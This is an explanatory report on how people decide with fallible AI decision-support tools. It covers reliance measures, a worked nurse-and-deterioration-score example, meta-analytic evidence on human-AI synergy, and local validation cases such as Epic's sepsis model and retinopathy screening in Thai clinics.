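# Human-machine teams with fallible AI decision support: when the tool improves decisions and when it makes them worse

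## What a human-machine decision team is and how its performance is measured

A human-machine decision team is a person and software working on the same decision, with the person making the final choice. The software, called a decision support tool, recommends an answer, computes a score or raises a warning. Lenders use such tools to assess loan applications, judges use them in bail decisions and doctors use them in diagnosis. All of these tools are sometimes wrong, so the quality of the decisions depends on both the tool's accuracy and the person's ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

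On a hospital ward at night, a screen shows a nurse a patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, along with a deterioration score, which is the software's estimate of how likely the patient is to become seriously ill in the next few hours. The nurse, who is the user, reads both, looks at the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. Her unaided baseline is how often she would decide correctly from the vital signs alone. The combination of nurse and score achieves augmentation if it does better than the nurse alone, and synergy if it also does better than the score alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) writes synergy as HAI > max(H, AI), where the terms stand for the performance of the combination, the human and the AI.

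A hospital can have augmentation, meaning its staff decide better with the score than without it, and still get worse decisions than if the score alone had triggered the call. This is the usual result. Across many experiments, *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found that human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation.

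Not everyone would call a person and a decision aid a "team." *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a National Academies review aimed at military uses, reserves the word for members who depend on one another and act with some autonomy. A soldier's map or helmet does not qualify, and by that standard a deterioration score probably doesn't either. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the metaphor altogether because he thinks it will lead users to expect a colleague when the system is only a tool. Here "team" means only the pair whose final decisions are marked right or wrong, so the dispute matters little for measurement. The review's more practical point is that people and AI will outperform either one alone only if the people can predict how the system behaves, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately with its output and control it in time.

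### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the user's belief that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, namely what the user does with the advice. An observer can measure reliance directly but has to ask the user about trust.

People can rely on a tool without trusting it, and trust it without relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser and still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A nurse with twelve patients may follow a score she dislikes because she has no time to do anything else. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

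A hospital that surveys its nurses about whether they trust the score will learn fairly little about what they do with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how much they followed its advice was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a tool. Half of the participants also saw which words had led to the tool's verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the tool's advice was correct, those participants accepted the advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Yet the two groups' trust ratings for the tool were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out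 of 7.

### Two errors and some of their causes

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms apply whatever the person's reason for accepting or rejecting the advice.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Anchoring, in which a judgement drifts towards the first answer a person sees or forms, can cause either over-reliance or under-reliance. A nurse who sees the tool's score before she examines the patient may anchor on the score, but if she forms her own opinion first, she may anchor on that and dismiss a correct warning.

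These ideas are older than modern AI. In 1976, in research on industrial process control, Sheridan and Johannsen described a human supervisor who sets an automated system's goals, watches for abnormal behaviour and steps in when something goes wrong. By 1981, aviation researchers were debating whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong instruction. On the ward, a nurse makes an error of omission by walking past a grey, sweating patient because the score is low, and an error of commission by summoning the emergency team for a patient whose sensor has fallen off. Kahn and colleagues' starkest example, which involves no AI, is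 a faulty accounting system that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran branches of the UK Post Office, because those who used its output found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose the hospital takes 100 past patients for whom it now knows whether a call to the doctor was needed. A nurse judges each one from the vital signs alone, and the software scores the same patients. The results fall into four groups.

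| Who is right, working separately | Cases | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Both nurse and score | 65 | 65 |
| Only the score | 20 | 20A |
| Only the nurse | 10 | 10B |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |

The nurse alone gets 65 + 10 = 75 right and the score alone gets 65 + 20 = 85. Now let them work together. A is the share of the 20 cases in which the nurse takes the score's correct advice and drops her own wrong answer. B is the share of the 10 cases in which she keeps her correct answer although the score contradicts it. Then:

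team score = 65 + 20A + 10B

If a nurse always follows the score, A = 1 and B = 0, and the team gets 85 cases right. If she always ignores it, A = 0 and B = 1, and the team gets 75 right. With perfect judgement about when to follow it, the team would get 95 right, because the nurse and the score are both wrong in the other five cases.

Real users fall somewhere in between. With A = 0.6 and B = 0.5, the team gets 65 + 12 + 5 = 82, which is augmentation without synergy because it is seven more than the nurse alone but three fewer than the score alone. If A rises to 0.9, the team gets 83 + 10B and beats the score alone when B is above 0.2, so a nurse who takes nearly all the good advice has to catch only a few of the tool's mistakes. With A = 0.3 and B = 0.3, the team gets 74, one fewer than the nurse alone, because she gains six cases from good advice and loses seven to bad advice.

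This team beats the nurse alone when 2A + B is greater than 1, and beats the score alone when 2A + B is greater than 2. A counts double because cases where only the score is right are twice as common as cases where only the nurse is right. If B is zero, the user never catches the tool's errors and can at best match its accuracy, so synergy is impossible.

The team's score falls to 74 only if the user distinguishes good advice from bad less well than chance. A user who cannot tell them apart, and follows the advice in a fixed share p of disagreements, has A = p and B = 1 − p. The team then scores 75 + 10p, which is never below 75. For the team to fall to 74, the nurse has to accept wrong advice more often (70% of the time) than right advice (30%). Schoeffer and colleagues regard discrimination worse than chance as less relevant in practice, though it could happen if the tool's errors look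 plausible while its correct advice looks odd.

More commonly, a tool does harm because it is weaker than its user on the cases at hand. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw advice without explanations had A of about 0.30 and B of about 0.72. On the nurse's 100 cases, those values would give 78 correct decisions, a modest gain. In the experiment, however, average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, though the change was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked reviews on which the tool was wrong half the time, so cases where only the user was right outnumbered cases where only the tool was right. A and B describe the user, so whether the tool helps also depends on the mix of cases.

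The formula rests on an assumption, which is that advice changes nothing in the 65 cases where both are right and the 5 where both are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision this is reasonable. A nurse whose own view matches the score has little reason to reverse it, although she might take a second look. It is weaker for open questions, where two wrong answers can differ and comparing them can lead to a third. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which experienced players committed to an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI teammates. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AI had been right, the team still arrived at the correct answer. Agreement could also do damage: when one of the two AI teammates repeated the humans' wrong answer, the humans failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. (These teams did achieve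 synergy overall, so it is possible.)

The formula also gives every case the same weight. On a ward, missing a patient who is about to collapse does far more harm than waking a doctor unnecessarily, so a hospital that cares about the difference should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

The acceptance rate, which is how often users accept the advice, is the easiest measure to collect because the software can log it, but it is nearly useless for judging whether users should have accepted the advice.

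In the example, the nurse with A = 0.6 and B = 0.5 accepts the score in 17 of the 30 disagreements, rightly in 12 and wrongly in 5. A colleague with A = 0.85 and B = 1 also accepts it 17 times, always rightly, and her team gets 92 cases right. Another with A = 0.35 and B = 0 accepts it 17 times, and her team gets 72 right. All three have the same acceptance rate, but the second nurse's team does better than either she or the tool would alone, and the third's does worse than she would without the tool.

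Schoeffer and colleagues show the same point for yes-or-no decisions in general. If a tool is right 70% of the time and the user follows it 70% of the time, the final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, and a user who follows it at random can expect 58%. At most, a low acceptance rate can rule out that users outperform the tool. If the tool is 90% accurate, for example, users who follow fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to follow. A high acceptance rate does not show that users outperform the tool.

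Accuracy alone also can't show whether a change to the tool helps users judge when to override it. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two imaginary changes to a tool's display, each of which raises decision accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first leads users to override the tool more often and to choose their overrides well. The second leads them to follow nearly all of its recommendations, and the few overrides that remain are all mistakes.

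### Measuring appropriate reliance

Measuring A and B requires knowing what the user would have answered without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant decide, see the advice, and then decide again. They call A "relative AI reliance" and B "relative self-reliance". They leave out all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because one cannot tell from them whether the user followed the tool or her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out these cases for the same reason.

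This practice has become common but is not universal. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a procedure with more than one step. Even so, 10 of the 22 took what they call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the person's first answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, split its results by whether the advice was right and found that people overrode wrong advice only 38 to 40% of the time.

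Rates of over- and under-reliance depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The nurse with A = 0.6 rejects eight correct recommendations, which is 9% of the 85 correct recommendations from the score but 40% of the 20 that could have corrected a mistake of hers. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it leaves out.

In a two-step test, people answer before they see the advice, and as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, they may anchor on that first answer. Many real users see the case and the advice at the same time, so A and B may be different on the ward than in the test.

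Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that calling an acceptance appropriate only if the advice turned out to be right mixes up two failings. A user may follow the tool too often or too seldom overall, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The paper defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the tool, and compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

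If we assume, generously, that the chart holds enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal nurse follows the score in 20 of the 30 disagreements and gets 95 cases right. An ideal nurse allowed to follow it only 17 times would get 92 right. The actual nurse also follows it 17 times but gets only 82 right, so she loses three cases by following the score too seldom and ten by following it at the wrong times. Urging her to trust the score more would address only the three cases, and the other ten call for something else, perhaps a better display or a reason to look harder at each case.

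Usually the chart does not contain enough information to identify every error, so the ideal is lower and has to be estimated. In the extreme case, where nothing distinguishes the score's errors from its correct advice, the best policy is to follow it every time, because it is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The case-by-case definition would still count each wrong recommendation she accepts as over-reliance, even though she had no better policy. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for tools whose errors are random. Their measures are meant for tools whose errors a person can learn to recognise, and whether a given tool is like that has to be tested.

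Anyone introducing a tool can work in the following order. The four counts come before A and B, so the first steps are to decide whether the tool is needed, given how well people do unaided, then to check the data and the tool's accuracy on local cases, and to set limits on its use. The next step is to test users and the tool together, including on cases where the tool is wrong, because B cannot be measured without them. The working arrangements are then settled: who judges first, what the user sees, how users check a recommendation, and how they are trained. Monitoring starts when the tool goes into use and continues for as long as it is used, because patients, software and nurses' skills all change.

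## Deciding whether the tool is needed

A hospital considering buying a deterioration score has four options. Its nurses can keep deciding unaided when to call the doctor, the score can trigger the call by itself, the nurses can see the score and then decide, or the hospital can try something simpler, such as a checklist or a fixed rule ("call the doctor if the patient takes more than 25 breaths a minute"). Comparing only nurses with and without the score would not show whether the score alone, or a rule that costs nothing, would do as well.

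Simple aids can be hard to beat. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Cameron and colleagues compared a simple objective score with the predictions of triage nurses, who assess patients as they arrive at an emergency department. The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would need a hospital bed 68.9% of the time, and the score did better. But the nurses beat the score when they were highly confident of an admission, so Cameron and colleagues suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they are certain.

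### What to measure first

The hospital needs to know how often its nurses are right unaided, how often the tool is right on the same patients, and how far their mistakes overlap. The overlap can't be worked out from the two accuracy figures alone. For example, a nurse might be right about 75 patients in 100 and a score right about 85. If she is also wrong about all 15 patients the score gets wrong, choosing between the two can't produce more than 85 correct answers, and the hospital may as well use the score alone. If they are never wrong about the same patient, perfect choices would give 100. The hospital can't tell which case is closer to its own from a supplier's accuracy figure measured at another hospital.

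Nover and colleagues compared triage nurses' predictions with a model's across 46,912 visits to six New York hospitals in September and October 2024. They wanted to find out whether staff could plan beds hours earlier. The 574 nurses recorded yes or no for whether the hospital would admit each patient. The researchers then ran the model on the same visits. It produced a probability of admission, so they also had to choose a cut-off above which the probability counted as a yes.

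| Prediction | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes home | 80.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, 30% cut-off | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, 50% cut-off | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% |
| Model, 50% cut-off, plus the nurse's vote | 86.2% | – | – |

Sensitivity is the share of actual admissions that a method flagged, and specificity is the share of the other visits that it left unflagged. Only 19% of visits ended in admission (the base rate), so predicting no admissions at all would be 80.6% accurate, just below the nurses' 81.6%. Accuracy also overstates how well the model did at the 50% cut-off, where it missed more than half of the admissions. The 30% cut-off is a fairer comparison, and there the model beat the nurses on both sensitivity and specificity.

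Adding the nurse's vote brought no improvement, but this was a fairly crude test of what a nurse can add. A yes counted the same whether the nurse was sure or guessing, and no nurse saw the model's prediction, so none could correct it. The model's inputs also included the nurses' triage notes and severity ratings, so their observations may have contributed a good deal to its predictions.

### What the experiments show on average

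The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which is also the source of the max(H, AI) definition of synergy. They screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and kept 74 papers containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is one measured difference, so an experiment that tries several displays can yield several.

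Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. It includes a correction because the raw ratio exaggerates the difference in small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score was 2.3 points lower.

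On average, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than the person alone (augmentation, g = 0.64), but this figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

The average effect of −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for a particular hospital, because results varied greatly between experiments and only about 2% of that variation was sampling error. Part of the variation came from the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as they do in most decision support, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, g was +0.19, although that gain was not statistically significant.

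Relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When it was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

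Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They may be right, but the pattern could arise without that difference. Suppose a nurse accepts half of the advice that would correct her (A = 0.5) and keeps 90% of her correct answers when the score contradicts them (B = 0.9). In the earlier 100 cases, where only the score was right 20 times and only the nurse 10 times, the team gets 65 + 10 + 9 = 84, one short of the score's 85. If those two counts are swapped, the same habits give 65 + 5 + 18 = 88, three more than the nurse gets alone, because she tends to keep her own answer and is now usually the one who is right when only one of them is.

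In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so the results mostly describe the first arrangement. The meta-analysis includes studies only up to June 2023, before most of the research on large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that can answer open questions in text. The main reply to the meta-analysis, a re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, concerns what users learn from feedback.

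Later results have not overturned the average shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The 2026 figures from *AutoAnalysis* show a slightly larger one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an LLM from OpenAI, on questions ranging from specialist science to detecting deception. The LLM was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on the people's and the LLM's confidence gave 69.3% accuracy.

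The people were right and the LLM wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. Using confidence to choose between their answers achieved very little of that possible gain, because the LLM was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People and LLMs can do better together than either does alone, as in the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, but a hospital should not count on it.

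### When two predictions can beat one

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the errors of people and machines differ. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs. Nobody saw anyone else's answer, so over-reliance could not distort the result.

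The underlying judgements of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. A program could therefore be a more useful partner than a second person, even if it was less accurate than either person. This matters to a hospital choosing between the tool and a second nurse to check the same charts.

A mixed pair beat both two people and two programs only when the person and the program were similarly accurate. The correlation determined how large the gap in accuracy could be, and even with no correlation, a large enough gap would have ruled out the advantage. Because the comparison was with other pairs, it does not show whether a hospital would do better with a nurse and a score or with the score alone.

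On the most distorted pictures, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only their answers. Adding the people's ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the programs' confidence as well raised it to 72.2%.

Following whichever of the nurse or the tool is more confident can lead to worse decisions than following the less accurate of the two alone. This can happen even when both have perfectly calibrated confidence, so that exactly 80% of the patients whom the nurse gives an 80% chance of deteriorating do deteriorate. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) considered every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They proved that if such a rule is never to do worse than the less accurate of the two, for any group of patients, it has to follow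 the same one practically every time, except when the other is completely certain.

An invented ward of 34 patients, which follows the construction in their proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Patients | Do they deteriorate? | Nurse's estimate | Score's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
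| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated. The nurse gives 15 patients an 80% chance of deteriorating, and 12 of them do. She gives five patients a 40% chance, and two deteriorate. If she calls the doctor whenever her estimate is above 50%, she makes the right decision for 29 of the 34 patients. She would also get 29 right by using the score alone. If she follows whichever estimate is further from 50%, or averages the two, she gets only 28 right.

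The damage comes from the six patients who stay well. The nurse's 80% is correct on average over 15 patients but wrong for all three whom the score puts at 40%. She is well calibrated across all her patients but not among those on whom she and the score disagree, and those are the patients for whom the hospital needs a rule.

If the nurse decides except where the score is at 100%, this gets 31 right, because the score corrects her on the two deteriorating patients she put at 40%. Based on this exception, Peng and colleagues suggest giving either the person or the software the main decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. Cameron and colleagues proposed something similar for triage nurses. However, the proof requires real certainty, and 95% is not enough. A nurse who feels certain is sometimes wrong, so a hospital would have to check how often.

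Records of past cases can also help. A hospital that had logged both estimates and the outcomes would notice that patients with an 80–40 split always stayed well, and could get all 34 right. The statistical model that Steyvers and colleagues used had this kind of information, since it learned how people and programs behaved together from pictures with known answers. Such records can also support a deferral rule, which sends some cases to a person and leaves others to the tool.

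The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not mean that combining usually does harm. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers where every mistake counts the same. If the hospital wanted a probability instead, judged by squared error, averaging the two would be safe. Unlike a fixed rule, a nurse can also look at the patient again when the score surprises her, and this may be the best reason to show it to her.

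### How accurate the tool has to be

A minimum accuracy for useful tools would make the decision much simpler, and a figure of 70% has circulated since 2007. Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies of people working with and without imperfect automated aids and rated each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt. A line fitted to the results crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with an interval from 63% to 77%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites a threshold of 70 to 75%.

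There is little evidence for it. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter criteria and actual effect sizes. They got 65%, but with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies contained any case in which performance fell, so without those two there is no crossing point. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

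A tool's measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. The software met the threshold only if they counted the many pairs that were in no danger and correctly triggered no warning. A deterioration score has the same problem, because most patients do not deteriorate on most nights, so a score that never gave a warning would appear highly reliable.

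The more basic objection is that a single threshold ignores the user. Take someone who can't tell good advice from bad and follows it in a share p of disagreements. By the earlier formula, the tool changes her accuracy by

p × (tool's accuracy − her unaided accuracy)

Someone who relies on a tool without being able to tell when it is wrong benefits only if it is more accurate than they are. A 65% accurate tool helps them if they are right 55% of the time unaided, but hurts them if they are right 80% of the time. If they can recognise some of its mistakes, a less accurate tool can still help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that when a tool's reliability is below roughly 75%, people may keep relying on advice they would do better to ignore.

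*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) replaces the single figure with a required accuracy for each type of user and task. In its simulation, an error means that the tool is wrong and the nurse follows it. A novice on a complex task needs a tool that is 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%. A nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task needs only 54% accuracy to keep errors below 20%. The looser target accounts for about a third of that gap, since the novice would need a tool that is 78% accurate to meet it.

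These numbers are not reliable enough to put in a contract. Tajima used experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates to estimate how reliance rises with accuracy, and assumed the effects of experience and complexity. In the main version of the model, Tajima also assumed that a nurse who overrides the tool is always right.

Tajima also relaxes the assumptions, and those results are more useful. If the experienced nurse is right no more than 70% of the time unaided, even a perfect tool can't bring errors on simple tasks below 10%, because she overrides it too often. If novices catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise accept, the tool accuracy they need to meet the 20% target falls from 78% to 52%. The hospital might gain more from making the tool's errors easier to catch than from paying for a more accurate tool.

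### When the tool is better than the user

Some tools now perform better than their users. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2026, compared diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians for 79 emergency patients. At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By the time the patients were admitted to a ward or intensive care, o1 did so in 79.7% of cases, and the physicians in 75.9% and 68.4%. As more information came in, o1's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to three. With 79 cases and two physicians, the exact gap is uncertain, but current models are considerably stronger than o1, which dates from 2024.

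DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) reports that Peter Brodeur, a co-author, said the team was in no way claiming AI was ready to replace physicians, and that he called for trials of physicians working with it. Such trials are necessary because a tool that outperforms physicians does not automatically improve their decisions when they use it. Tajima cites a randomised trial in which access to an LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources.

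Leaving ethics and law aside, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all if the tool is better. The question is serious because people can make poor use of accurate tools. They rely more on better tools, but according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* their reliance increases less than the extra accuracy warrants, so they fall further behind what they could achieve. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people used a highly accurate aid's advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

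A better tool also leaves the user less to contribute. Suppose the score improves to 95 right in 100 while the nurse stays at 75, and she is right about three of the five patients the score gets wrong. There are then 23 patients about whom only the score is right. Even if she catches all three errors, she has to accept the score's advice on at least 21 of those 23 for the team to beat the score alone. Very few users in these experiments came close to judging advice that well.

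Accountability is one reason to keep a person in the decision. Someone has to answer for a missed patient, and the law may require a human decision. Where the law requires one, augmentation is the right standard, and the hospital need not consider whether the score alone would have done better. But accountability doesn't by itself justify having a nurse approve every recommendation. If she cannot spot the errors, she takes the blame for them without protecting anyone, and it would be more honest to make a named manager responsible for the tool.

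Rare cases are a better reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a few errors may have extreme consequences, so a person who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she prevents the worst ones. For example, a nurse who wrongly overrules the score on three routine patients but rightly overrules it on one who would have died lowers accuracy but makes the ward safer. Researchers would have to test whether nurses do this. Xu and colleagues showed people the LLM's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the LLM's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong.

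The strongest argument is probably that the nurse knows things the tool doesn't. She can see that a patient is grey, or hear from his daughter that he is not himself, and this information makes her mistakes differ from the tool's. Some of it can go into the tool instead, as the triage notes did in New York. The forecast there only helps plan beds, and a doctor still decides on each admission, so automating the forecast seems reasonable.

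On a ward at night, the stakes are higher and much of what the nurse notices never reaches the record. The hospital could have the score trigger a call to the doctor automatically and let the nurse call too, with no way for either to cancel the other's call. This would miss fewer deteriorating patients than using the score alone, but it would also wake the doctor unnecessarily more often. The hospital would have to decide how many unnecessary calls it would accept to catch one more deteriorating patient.

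## Checking the data and the tool's local accuracy

The number of unnecessary calls a score causes depends on the hospital as well as the score, so a supplier's accuracy figure isn't enough to predict it. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, what monitors and laboratories they have, and how their staff keep records, and the condition may be several times as common at one as at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of prediction tools from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, and compared their AUROCs. The AUROC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

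Epic's deterioration score did about as well in other hospitals as the company had reported (0.79 against 0.80), although individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Its first score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in outside tests, which averaged 0.65 against the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and one hospital got 0.54. A buyer could not have told from Epic's own figures which score would perform as reported in other hospitals.

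### Four faults in the data

Even a good tool can give wrong results when the bedside data are wrong. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 deterioration scores that hospitals had put into use. Only half of the developers reported any step for catching errors such as impossible vital signs. If a nurse types a temperature of 73 instead of 37, a score without such a step may treat it as real.

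The training data may also leave out some of the patients the tool is later used on. Most of the 12 developers used data only from adults on ordinary wards, and a few also left out maternity patients. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate, so a score built without data from pregnant women could give false warnings if a hospital used it on a maternity ward. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases the developers used and those the tool is now used on.

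Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the one that matters. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers of Epic's first sepsis score used billing codes to identify past patients with sepsis, and treated the time a clinician intervened as the onset. But hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases, so the score was partly trained to predict what doctors already suspected. Deterioration scores have a similar weakness. Nine of the 12 scores count an unplanned move to intensive care as deterioration, and that depends partly on a doctor's judgement and on whether a bed is free.

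Data can also be out of date or deliberately false. When a current blood result is missing, many scores use an earlier one, but a reassuring result from the morning means little if the patient started bleeding at noon. Patients rarely try to falsify the data behind a deterioration score, but in military use an enemy has good reason to do so, for example by parking decoy vehicles where a satellite will photograph them.

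### The Epic sepsis score

Epic released its first sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the score on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The score raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

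Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold would not have improved the AUROC of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh thought that the company's definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

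Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running unseen on the same patients. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients the new one flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old one.

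This is an improvement, but the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases caught. The new version gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the score caught about 42% of the total there in advance. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, and more than 100 were still using the original.

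### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, who need regular checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away to be read, and results could take ten weeks. There was a strong case for trying Google Health's tool, which could read a photo in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

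Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used a deep learning tool in 11 clinics. MIT Technology Review's account of the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed nothing was wrong. The tool also had to upload each image, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours because the internet was slow.

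No one could have predicted any of this from the accuracy figure. An earlier test on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 "gradable" images, which excluded unreadable ones by design. If a tool rejects 20 images in 100 and reads 90% of the rest correctly, it gives the correct answer for 72. Refusing to read a blurred image is safer than guessing, but a clinic should count the refusals when it decides how useful the tool is.

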